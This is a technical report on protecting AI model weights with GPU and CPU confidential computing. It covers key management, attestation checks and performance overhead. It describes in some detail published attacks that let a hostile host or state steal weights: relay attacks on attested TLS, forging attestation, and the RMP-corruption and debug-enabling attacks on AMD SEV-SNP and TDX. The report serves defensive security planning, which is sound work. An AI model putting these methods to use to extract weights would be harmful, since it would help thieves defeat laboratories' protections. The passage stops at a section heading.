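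According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a server card whose memory chips sit outside the GPU package, encrypts traffic between the GPU and that memory. The notes include no such statement for the B200, whose HBM sits inside the package. NVIDIA probably encrypts memory that an attacker could reach with a probe on the circuit board and relies on the package to protect HBM. It has not confirmed this in either document, so a laboratory should assume that weights in a B200's HBM are unencrypted and protected only by access control.

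Vera Rubin, the third generation, extends the protected area from a server to a rack. NVIDIA's product page describes a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus in the rack. NVIDIA also says that the system protects GPU memory but does not say whether it uses encryption or access control, so the question of whether HBM is encrypted remains open for Rubin as well.

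Because NVIDIA makes the Vera CPU, a Rubin rack does not depend on Intel's or AMD's TEE. That removes one chip maker from the trusted computing base, along with flaws specific to its design. But it leaves NVIDIA responsible for the CPU, the GPU, the links and the reference values for attestation. Vera is also new, so outside researchers have had less time to find weaknesses in it than in Intel's and AMD's designs, which have been available for years.

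| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted through a bounce buffer | Same, with direct encrypted access planned | Encrypted, according to VentureBeat |
| GPU memory | Plain, with access control | Access control; NVIDIA does not document HBM encryption | Protected, by means NVIDIA does not specify |
| GPU to GPU | Plain | Encrypted | Encrypted |
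| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |
| CPU in the trusted base | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | NVIDIA Vera |

NVIDIA has also introduced Confidential Bare Metal for AI laboratories that use other companies' data centres. It launched on October 21, 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. The laboratory gets a dedicated server, which it operates and verifies itself, while the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. ANSSI recommends this kind of dedicated hardware. It removes other customers and the provider's hypervisor from the server, but the provider's technicians still have physical access to it.

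### Chips from other makers

AMD's Instinct GPUs compete most directly with NVIDIA's. VentureBeat contrasts Vera Rubin with AMD's Helios rack, writing that NVIDIA builds confidential computing into every component while AMD "prioritizes open standards" for connecting chips. An open connection standard makes it easier to mix suppliers, but a laboratory cannot infer from it whether the GPU keeps its host out. AMD's server CPUs can admit a trusted device to a CVM through a feature called SEV-TIO. Gu and colleagues explain that such schemes need matching support in the accelerator, so SEV-TIO on the CPU alone does not make an attached Instinct GPU confidential.

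Google runs Private AI Compute, a service it announced in November 2025, on its own accelerators, called TPUs. The service runs Gemini models in what Google calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves and is designed to keep even Google's staff from accessing users' data. Google owns the model, the chip and the data centre. An outside laboratory that rented TPUs and wanted to keep its weights from Google would have to rely on hardware Google designed and on Google's own evidence about that hardware.

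Amazon's Trainium accelerators raise the same issue. They run in servers built on Amazon's Nitro System, which replaces ordinary host software with dedicated cards and a minimal hypervisor. Amazon says this design leaves its employees no way to log in to the host. That is a strong defence against a rogue administrator, but it depends on access restrictions enforced by hardware and firmware that Amazon controls. Before putting weights on a TPU or a Trainium chip, a laboratory would want to know whether the accelerator signs its own attestation report and whether it encrypts its memory and its links to other chips.

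Huawei researchers designed Ascend-CC (2024) for the company's Ascend accelerators so that the host, including its CPU, does not have to be trusted. The model, the user's data and the operators all reach the accelerator encrypted. The host gives up control of a region of accelerator memory and loses access to it before decryption begins. The accelerator also attests to the task it is about to run, so the host cannot substitute a different one undetected. The researchers ran Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on their implementation and reported little slowdown.

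Ascend-CC comes closer than NVIDIA's design to the SL5 draft's requirement that the accelerator stay secure when an attacker controls the server around it. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's TEE would not expose the weights. However, the accelerator's firmware has more to do, and a flaw there would be as damaging as a TEE flaw in NVIDIA's design. Removing the CPU from the trusted base also doesn't protect unencrypted weights in accelerator memory from a physical probe. For a Western laboratory, Ascend-CC mainly shows that the approach can work, since a Huawei chip would raise its own supply-chain concerns.

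### What the protection costs

The most detailed measurements of confidential mode's overhead on Blackwell come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company with a commercial interest in showing that the overhead is low. They used one server with two Intel processors and eight B200s, and ran each test with confidential mode on and off, keeping the disks, models and GPUs the same.

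| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, well-configured inference | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, well-configured inference | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, well-configured inference | About 3% |
| One GPU, standard inference software without fixes | 34 to 39% |
| Eight GPUs, training with 16-bit numbers | 10 to 13% |
| Eight GPUs, training with 8-bit numbers | 24% longer per step |

The arithmetic itself hardly slows down, because the GPU computes on plain weights in its own memory. The cost comes from communication. Every time the CPU tells the GPU to run a small program, the command has to pass through the encrypted control channel. This raised the time for each launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, which leads to a simple estimate for *N* launches per step:

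$$\text{added time per step} \approx N \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

With vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, each step of text generation needed about 185 launches. The formula predicts that confidential mode adds 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that had taken 4.51. The formula underestimated the increase in a synthetic test with 181 separate launches, where confidential mode added 3.7 milliseconds. Each launch also added about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs were in use, so 12 microseconds is better treated as a minimum.

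The usual remedy is to record the sequence of launches and submit it as one unit, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph. In the synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41x to 1.04x.

The losses of 34 to 39% have a related cause. Serving software normally starts the next step while the previous result is still being copied back to the CPU. Confidential mode makes the software wait for that copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle between steps. At 64 simultaneous requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. A patch that moves the copy to a separate worker removed almost all of the loss in a test on another model, but the standard serving software did not yet include it.

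NVLink encryption slows communication between GPUs, and software cannot remove the slowdown. Direct copies between GPUs lost 11 to 18% of their bandwidth, and the delay for small writes rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The paper reports a loss of about 10% for operations that combine results from all the GPUs, but its bandwidth figures imply 13 to 16%. Training slows the most because the GPUs exchange results constantly. Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers takes less time, so communication makes up more of each step.

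The 1.5% and 3% figures describe one favourable workload, with 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of input, 2,048 of output and 32 simultaneous requests. On the same eight GPUs, cutting the output to 256 tokens raised the loss to 14.4%. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and the resulting slowdown takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. The loss also depends on how the operator divides the model among the GPUs. When GPUs shared the work on each attention calculation, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For a different model, divided so that each GPU handled attention on its own, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%.

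NVIDIA's own measurements fall in a similar range. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but the tests it reports on B300 GPUs show throughput losses of 1% to 7.5%. NVIDIA, too, has an interest in the result, and both sets of tests relied on patched serving software.

Loading the weights is much slower in confidential mode. In one test, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB per second from CPU to GPU, compared with 51.6 without protection. In another, they measured about 10 GB per second in confidential mode. If a trillion one-byte weights are split across eight GPUs, each GPU holds 125 GB. If all eight could load in parallel at the confidential-mode speeds, loading would take 13 to 36 seconds, which is tolerable for a model that then stays in memory for weeks.

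Neither study measured a model spread over several servers. Confidential mode on Blackwell blocks the feature that lets a GPU exchange data directly with a network card, so traffic between servers must pass through the CPU and its bounce buffers. Large services often process the prompt on one server and generate the answer on another, which requires moving a lot of data between them. Asad and Grunseid expect this arrangement to be harder under confidential computing, but nobody has yet published measurements of the performance overhead on Blackwell.

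## Releasing the decryption key only to verified machines

An accelerator can protect weights only after they reach it. Before that, they are an encrypted file that anyone with the key can read on an ordinary computer. The most detailed public plan for guarding the key is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic. The plan assumes that the attacker fully controls the servers and network around the TEE. Its security therefore depends on the key management service (KMS) releasing the key only to the right program.

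### From encrypted file to running model

The plan uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays in the KMS, encrypts ("wraps") the data key. In outline:

$$C = E_{K_{\text{data}}}(W), \qquad w = E_{K_{\text{KMS}}}(K_{\text{data}}), \qquad r = E_{pk}(K_{\text{data}})$$

Here *W* stands for the weights, *C* for the encrypted file and *w* for the wrapped key. The KMS's reply, *r*, is the data key encrypted with a public key, *pk*, that the program in the TEE has just generated. Only a few dozen bytes of key pass through the KMS, even if the model takes up a terabyte. The procedure runs as follows:

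1. The laboratory encrypts the weights with the data key, has the KMS wrap that key, and puts both results in ordinary cloud storage.
2. It builds the enclave program, which loads and runs models, and enters the program's measurement in the KMS's access policy.
3. The host launches the program in a TEE and copies in the encrypted weights and the wrapped key.
4. The program generates a fresh public and private key and obtains an attestation report that contains the public one.
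5. It opens an encrypted connection to the KMS and sends the report and the wrapped key.
6. The KMS checks the report, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the program's public key and sends it back.
7. The program recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The host carries all these messages, but only as ciphertext. The enclave program contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them.

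The size of the weights makes them harder to encrypt safely. Every cipher has a limit on how much data one key can safely encrypt, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that large models may reach it sooner than other data. AES-GCM allows at most about 64 GiB in a single message, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 15 messages, each with its own counter value. Using a value twice under the same key would leak information about the weights.

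Laboratories usually train models outside a TEE, so an unencrypted copy of the weights exists before the procedure begins. If that copy stays on a research cluster, an attacker could steal it without compromising the KMS. Under the plan, the laboratory would either destroy the copy after encryption or train inside a TEE as well.

### What the KMS has to compare

Suppose a laboratory runs a model on an AMD server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, and release 12 of its enclave program has the (made-up) measurement a41f. The KMS sends the program a random number, *n*. The program asks the AMD Secure Processor for a report and fills the 64 free bytes with

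$$\text{SHA-512}(n \,\|\, pk)$$

where ∥ means that one value follows the other. The KMS must then compare these values:

| Value | What it must match | What happens if the KMS skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Root of the certificate chain | AMD's root key, stored in the KMS in advance | An attacker can sign reports with a home-made key |
| Revocation status | No entry for this chip on AMD's list | A chip with a compromised key passes |
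| Signature | The report's contents and the chip's key | Anyone can edit the report |
| Measurement | a41f | A different program gets the key |
| Debug setting | Off | The host can read the program's memory |
| Firmware versions | The laboratory's minimum or newer | Firmware with a known flaw passes |
| Chip identity | The laboratory's inventory | An attacker's own server gets the key |
| The 64 free bytes | The hash of *n* and *pk* | An attacker can reuse an old report or insert another public key |
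| Eight GPU reports | Fresh random numbers, valid signatures, unrevoked certificates and NVIDIA's reference measurements | The weights may go to a GPU with flawed firmware |
| Model requested | The models that release 12 may load | A program approved for a small model can open the largest one |

The KMS can check the GPU reports itself or leave this to the enclave program. Leaving it to the program is safe only if the program does not request the key until all eight GPUs have passed. The KMS then also relies on the program's measurement as its only evidence that the program behaves this way.

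Finding the right reference values takes work. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* points out that hardware for producing measurements is widespread, but the infrastructure for verifying them is missing. A laboratory can calculate the measurement of software it has built, but if the cloud provider supplies the virtual firmware, the laboratory needs the provider to give it an exact copy and advance notice of every update.

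### Three places for the KMS

A well-designed KMS never reveals its own key, but it unwraps data keys for anyone its access policy allows. An administrator who can edit that policy can therefore grant anyone permission to decrypt the weights.

The most convenient choice is the cloud provider's own KMS, which may already be able to check reports from the provider's TEEs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this could fail on Amazon's cloud. An attacker takes over the laboratory's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and looks up which key protects them. The attacker then edits the key's policy to let the account itself use the key, and has the KMS decrypt the weights. Flawless hardware would not help, because the attack does not involve the TEE. A bribed administrator could do the same, and so could the provider, which runs the machines that enforce the policy.

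Alternatively, the laboratory can run a KMS on its own machine. According to the plan, this eliminates the risk that an attacker will edit the policy. That seems too strong, because although the cloud account could no longer change the policy, somebody still has to administer the new machine. The laboratory would also have to protect the keys, secure a connection over an outside network and write its own code for checking attestation reports. A mistake in that code could release the key to a malicious program.

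The KMS can also run inside the TEE, so that the key is created and kept there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 conditions effectively require this. However, some CVMs have no protected permanent storage, so a KMS running in one has to stay on and keep the key in encrypted memory. A power cut would then destroy the key unless the laboratory had a recovery procedure, and that procedure would give attackers another way in.

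Contrast, confidential computing software from the company Edgeless Systems, had a flaw of this kind. *Contrast's unauthenticated recovery allows Coordinator impersonation* (GitLab, 2025) explains that Contrast's central service, the Coordinator, did not verify the secret seed it received during recovery. An attacker could start a Coordinator that passed validation but used a seed the attacker had chosen. The attacker could then, in some cases, impersonate the real Coordinator by redirecting network traffic to the fake one.

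Running the KMS in a TEE is the best of these choices against state-level attackers, but a method of reading the memory of the model server's CVM may also work on the KMS. The laboratory also still needs a way to approve new releases, and whoever controls approvals has much the same power as the old policy administrator. Requiring several people to approve each change would make bribery harder. Wherever the KMS runs, an attacker with a stolen attestation key could forge a report that it would accept.

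Wherever the KMS runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption. For the riskiest models, they suggest keeping the KMS disconnected until a server has to load the weights. A model may stay in memory for weeks, so the KMS could be offline most of the time.

### Builds, debug mode and retired releases

If an attacker slips code into the enclave program while the laboratory is building it, the laboratory will measure and approve the altered program. The reproducible build process that makes the measurement predictable also helps catch this tampering, because the laboratory and the cloud provider can each build the program from the same source code on their own machines and compare the results. If any step, from compiling to packaging for the TEE, gives varying output, they can instead use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or adopt a program that outsiders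 have already checked. Both alternatives rely more on human judgement.

If both sides use the same tampered compiler or library, though, they will produce the same tampered program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference that showed SGX build tools being downloaded over an unencrypted web connection, where an attacker on the network could alter them. They recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

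Debug mode lets developers look inside a TEE while a program runs. On AMD and Intel hardware, the attestation report records the debug setting separately from the measurement, so a program can have the same measurement in debug mode as in normal operation. A KMS that checked only the measurement would release the key to a program whose memory the host could read.

Old releases are dangerous too. Suppose release 11 of the example program had a bug in the code that reads users' requests, and release 12 fixes it. If the policy still lists release 11, an attacker who controls the host can launch it on genuine hardware. Every check succeeds, and the attacker then uses the bug to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". To prevent this attack, the laboratory has to delete each release from the policy when retiring it.

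An attacker can also try to run old firmware on the chip. AMD's signing key depends on the firmware version, so a chip running old firmware cannot pass as up to date. The KMS can reject that chip if the laboratory has raised the minimum version. Operators have a reason to delay raising it, because doing so locks out every server that has not yet been updated.

If a chip's key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate, but that doesn't help if the manufacturer's signing key leaks. An attacker who controls the network may block the KMS from checking the revocation list. The KMS should refuse to release the decryption key until it has checked the list, even though an outage at the manufacturer would then prevent servers from loading the model. Servers that already hold the weights would keep running.

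Revocation stops future key releases but cannot take back a key that has already been released. After an incident, the laboratory has to shut down the affected TEEs and re-encrypt the weights with a new data key, but someone who already has the old file and the old key can still read the model.

### What runs, but not where

An attestation report contains no information about the building a machine is in, who owns the machine or who can reach its circuit board. This matters because the physical attacks that chip makers exclude from their threat models are much easier on a machine the attacker owns.

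A state that stole the encrypted weights and the wrapped key could buy its own AMD server, attach an interposer to the memory, launch release 12 and ask the KMS for the data key. The signature, measurement and firmware version would all be correct. Of the checks in the table, only the chip's identity would show that the server was not the laboratory's, and only if the laboratory had kept an inventory of its own chips. A customer renting cloud servers may not know in advance which chips it will get.

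*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found the same gap in attested TLS. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. In the protocols the paper analysed, the report replaces the certificate that normally identifies the server, so an attacker can divert a connection to any machine in the world that runs the same software in a TEE. If one such TEE is compromised, the attacker can use it against every client.

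*TEE Anchor (2026)* proposes adding proof of which organisation a machine belongs to, which would exclude the state's own server. But the proposal assumes that physical attacks are infeasible at a trustworthy organisation, so it would not stop a bribed technician there.

### Relay attacks on attested TLS

In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the client and a genuine TEE, obtains a real report from the TEE, and presents it to the client as its own. The client then encrypts its secrets for the attacker. To prevent this, the TEE has to include a value in the report that ties the report to one connection. Engineers call this binding.

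Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven binding methods. All of them send the report during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which both sides agree on their keys. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. For any report, they wanted the following to hold:

$$\text{client accepts it with key } x \ \wedge\ \text{TEE issues it with key } y \ \Rightarrow\ x = y$$

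If this fails, the client and the TEE are on different connections with someone in between. The researchers tested three successive secrets: the shared secret from the Diffie–Hellman exchange, the key for the rest of the handshake, and the key for application data. The last matters most because it protects what the client actually sends. Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697 of CVSS 7.5)*, gives the results:

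| Value in the report | Known users | Strongest secret it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's AI system, before an update | None |
| Separate random number for attestation | – | None |
| "Early exporter", derived from the client's first message | – | Shared secret |
| Server's public key | – | None |
| Attestation random number and early exporter | – | Shared secret |
| Attestation random number and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design | None |
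| Attestation random number, public key and early exporter | A draft internet standard | Shared secret |

None of the seven binds the application key, and all allow relay attacks. If the attestation report contains only a random number, the attacker forwards the client's number to the TEE and passes the resulting report back to the client. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. The attacker could get that key if a software bug leaks it or if a component outside the TEE supplied it.

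CVE-2026-33697 is a flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI on confidential data, and involves a leaked private key. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on AMD and Intel hardware. The flaw's severity score is 7.5 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) shows that this score assumes local access and a complex attack. It suggests firmware updates and stricter attestation policies but says no complete workaround exists.

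Developers have responded in different ways. In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI's makers acknowledge the flaw. The paper also names Meta's Private Processing, which is used for WhatsApp. The consortium project archived its code in July 2026, and the company Privasys switched to another method in September. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable that month, in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*.

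They also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because its severity score is higher than those of recent hardware attacks. This comparison is weak evidence, since TEE.fail, for instance, has no score. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the flaw is in how these systems bind reports to connections and does not compromise the hardware's root of trust. He works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the researchers' own analysis supports him on this point.

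Pattern Labs and Anthropic's procedure offers some protection against relays. The KMS encrypts the data key with the public key in the report, so an attacker who only passes messages along cannot read the data key. This protection depends on the private key staying secret, and Sardar and colleagues note that a valid report does not show how the program generated that key. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, had a flaw that made them return poor random numbers while signalling success. A program that relied on such numbers alone could generate a guessable key.

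Several fixes are available or under development:

- Sardar and his co-authors designed a new binding that reaches the handshake key but not the application key. They recommend completing the handshake first and sending the report afterwards, tied to a secret from the finished connection. Sardar believes that this can bind the application key.
- Van Lare likewise recommends attesting first and supplying secrets afterwards.
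- Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, present TLSLatch, which attests that the server's temporary TLS key came from inside the CVM. It blocks outgoing traffic until the check succeeds and requires no changes to existing applications.

A key management service (KMS) exchanges only a few messages each time a server loads a model, so attesting after the handshake is the natural choice. The KMS should still check the chip's identity, because the machine at the other end can be the wrong one even when the attestation is bound to the connection.

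### Stealing encrypted weights to read later

The plan lets a laboratory store encrypted weights with less protection than the TEE, because it assumes nobody can read them without the key. A state could copy the file and wait until the KMS fails or someone breaks the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this "harvest now, decrypt later" attack among the risks. Several results from 2026 affect how seriously a laboratory should take it.

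AES, the cipher that protects the file, looks safe. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a better attack on a version of AES-128 shortened from ten rounds to seven, found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous one, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), but it still needs an impractical amount of chosen data. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson sees no threat to AES and suggests that the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be the more significant result. A laboratory can also use AES-256, which has 14 rounds.

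Public-key cryptography is at greater risk. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 and to finish moving critical ones earlier.

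They did not name the affected algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed, while the larger P-384 curve and RSA may serve as stopgaps. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) replies that the NSA already recommended P-384 and RSA before the discovery, so its wording does not settle the matter. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the flaw affects a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography. This fits Valsorda's reading but does not confirm which curves are affected.

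An attacker may be able to read the stolen file without breaking AES. When the KMS sends the data key over the network to the enclave program, the program's public key and TLS protect it. If both use a vulnerable elliptic curve, an attacker who recorded the exchange could recover the data key and decrypt the weights.

Attestation signatures are also at risk. AMD signs its reports with P-384, but Intel's TDX uses the 256-bit curve P-256. If Valsorda is right, an attacker might be able to forge an Intel report and ask the KMS for the key without having a TEE. The laboratory can't fix this by itself, because Intel chooses the signature algorithm.

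A laboratory can protect the key exchange with ML-KEM, the main post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys. Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on ML-KEM at the end of November, but Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, too many to be practical. The cryptographers who reviewed it still recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery cannot break them all. A laboratory should combine schemes in this way before it releases the key for its next model. It should also restrict access to the encrypted file, to make it harder for attackers to copy it now and decrypt it later.

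## Testing the isolation against a hostile host

Even if the key service makes every check correctly, the weights can still be stolen if the host then breaks into the CVM. An attacker who controls the host's software can try this without physically tampering with the server. A cloud provider already has that control, and others can gain it by recruiting the right administrator.

Outsiders can sometimes get partway to controlling a host. *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), from the security news site The Hacker News, reports a bug in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Researchers used it to read 127 GB of a DigitalOcean server's memory from inside an ordinary virtual machine. Reading a host's memory doesn't give an attacker control of the host, but it may reveal passwords and keys that help them gain it.

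AMD and Intel can't dismiss attacks by a hostile host as out of scope, as they do with physical attacks.

### AMD's Reverse Map Table

SEV-SNP's ownership table, the Reverse Map Table (RMP), has an entry for every 4 KB page of memory, giving the page's owner and what they may do with it. In simplified form, the hardware applies this rule whenever someone tries to write:

$$x \text{ may write to page } p \iff \text{owner}(p) = x$$

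A server with a terabyte of memory has about 270 million pages, so AMD keeps the table in ordinary memory. The table therefore needs entries that protect its own pages. A toy example shows why those entries matter most:

| Page | Contents | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | CVM memory holding some of the weights | The CVM |
| 200 | The CVM's record, with its measurement and debug setting | AMD Secure Processor |
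| 300 | The RMP itself | AMD Secure Processor |
| 400 | Host software | The host |

Suppose an attacker makes the host the owner of page 300. The host can now rewrite all the other entries. Taking over page 100 would yield only ciphertext because the host lacks the encryption key, so the host takes over page 200, turns on the debug setting, and asks the Secure Processor to decrypt page 100, as a developer would when debugging. The host could also copy an approved program's measurement into a malicious program's record, and the Secure Processor would then sign a false attestation report.

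The table cannot protect itself until the Secure Processor has filled it in, which happens when the hypervisor switches on SEV-SNP. AMD needs other defences during that step. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published three ways to bypass them.

### Three attacks on the table's set-up

While the Secure Processor fills in the RMP, a temporary barrier at the memory controller keeps the main processor cores out. *RMPocalypse* (2025) describes how the host could prepare a write in the processor's cache, where the barrier did not apply. Once the barrier was lifted after set-up, the cache passed the write on to memory. The RMP's check did not stop the write either, because it examines writes before they enter the cache, and this one was already there.

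Changing eight bytes was enough to corrupt the entry that protects the table. The attack worked every time and affected every AMD processor generation that supports SEV-SNP (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5). The researchers used it to read and change CVM memory and to forge attestation reports.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on the route between the Secure Processor and memory. That route runs through Infinity Fabric, AMD's interconnect between the pieces of silicon that make up a modern server processor. The motherboard's boot firmware sets some of the interconnect's routing rules. AMD had locked the rules for memory, but hostile firmware could still change the rules for attached devices, which took precedence. The attacker could then divert the Secure Processor's writes so that they never reached the table, and SEV-SNP still reported a successful start.

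AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to firmware that failed to verify a lock. AMD fixed the flaw, but the ETH Zurich team then found Mior, a separate software-only attack on the same interconnect (*Mior*, 2026).

Mior sends the Secure Processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card that the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team believes the Secure Processor reads the values back to check them, and the card can return the expected ones. Start-up then finishes without errors, but part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, remains unset.

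The team tested Mior on an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor. In the first test, the team turned on debugging for a CVM that had disabled it, then read and wrote the CVM's memory. This succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In the second test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding, an optional feature that stops the host from reading encrypted CVM memory, turned on.

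Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card. AI servers already contain several PCIe devices, so the last requirement is easy to meet. Changing the boot firmware is easy for a cloud provider but an extra step for an intruder who has taken over only the hypervisor. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected but could not test them because it had no set-up for changing their boot firmware.

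AMD lists a fix dated August 12, 2026 in its SEV firmware, the code the Secure Processor runs to manage CVMs. It plans to give server makers a full platform firmware package in December.

### Turning the Secure Processor against the CVM

Two related attacks reportedly needed only hypervisor privileges. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) exploited the Secure Processor's power to configure the whole chip. The host could redirect some of the Secure Processor's routine memory accesses to the chip's configuration registers, making it change settings the host had no right to change. The researchers used this to switch off the protection that keeps attached devices out of CVM memory. They forged attestation reports and enabled debugging on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors with 100% success.

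In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found a setting that makes the Secure Processor bypass the CPU's caches. Caches hold recent changes that have not yet reached main memory, so the Secure Processor could read outdated values, and the host could overwrite what the Secure Processor had just written. They again turned on debugging and gained access to the CVM's memory on both generations.

AMD accepted both findings as within SEV-SNP's threat model, but it described Staleus as less serious than the researchers did. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that the attack requires precise timing and rates it 4.0 out of 10, whereas Schlüter and Shinde report a 100% success rate. Neither this rating nor AMD's 5.9 for Fabricked counts any loss of confidentiality, although the researchers could read the CVM's memory in both attacks. A laboratory that installs updates in order of severity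 score would fix both flaws late.

*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains why such flaws recur. AMD designed the interconnect for machines whose hypervisor and boot firmware were trusted, but SEV-SNP later treated both as potential attackers. The interconnect's settings involve dozens of components, and the paper argues that nobody can test every combination or formally verify the whole. Mior worked despite the fix for Fabricked, which supports this argument.

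### Corrupting the program inside the CVM

Other attacks leave the RMP intact but make the program in the CVM run incorrectly. In CacheWarp (2023), researchers at the German institute CISPA made the processor discard recent writes before they reached memory, so the program continued with older values. For example, if a login program has just recorded a failed password, discarding that write can leave an older value that means success. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CacheWarp let attackers break into encrypted virtual machines and gain higher privileges. AMD released a microcode update, a change to the processor's built-in instructions, for its Zen 3 server chips.

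*StackWarp*, a follow-up by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues at CISPA, shows how a hostile host can shift the pointer that tracks a program's current position in its working memory. The program then reads the wrong data or returns to the wrong place in its code. The attack recovered an RSA-2048 private key from a single faulty signature and got past password checks. It relies on hyperthreading, which lets two programs share one processor core, so operators could block it by turning hyperthreading off until they had installed the microcode update.

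Heckler (2024), another ETH Zurich attack, used interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause one task and handle another. A CVM needs some interrupts from its host to work. The researchers sent an unexpected interrupt at the right moment, which made the CVM's own software change a value that a program was using and let them bypass login checks. The attack affected both SEV-SNP and TDX. Linux developers responded by making the CVM's kernel reject the interrupts involved.

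A laboratory can make these attacks harder by removing login services from the enclave program, since a server that only runs a model does not need them. A faulty signature could still reveal a private key, so the program should check each signature before sending it.

### What Google and Intel found in TDX

Most of the published attacks above are on AMD, but this doesn't show that Intel's isolation is stronger. Schlüter and colleagues first planned to study both companies but dropped Intel because its check for a misconfigured interconnect is proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD offered documentation and open-source code. Staleus does not apply to TDX, which has no separate security processor of this kind. Giersfeld and colleagues leave open whether Intel has weaknesses similar to BreakFAST.

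The best evidence on Intel comes from two reviews that Google carried out with the company's cooperation. In the first, published in 2023, researchers spent nine months examining 81 possible lines of attack on TDX and confirmed 10 security flaws, which Intel fixed before the final release. The reviewers could work with Intel's engineers, so they had a better chance of finding flaws than outsiders with a retail processor.

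The second review covered TDX 1.5, which added live migration, a way to move a running CVM to another server. It found five vulnerabilities and dozens of lesser weaknesses. The most serious vulnerability was that, during migration, a hostile host could change a CVM's settings after they were checked but before they were used. The host could then turn on debugging and read the decrypted memory. Intel has fixed this flaw too, but the result was much the same as in the attacks on AMD. De Meulemeester and colleagues also enabled debugging on TDX, using a device on the memory bus.

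A laboratory that does not need to move running CVMs should not use live migration, because restarting the model on another server takes only minutes and requires a fresh attestation.

New flaws in TDX keep appearing. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. Some fixes for that batch were still pending or unavailable. In 2025, Google also disclosed EntrySign, an AMD flaw that let attackers load forged microcode.

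### From a broken CVM to the weights

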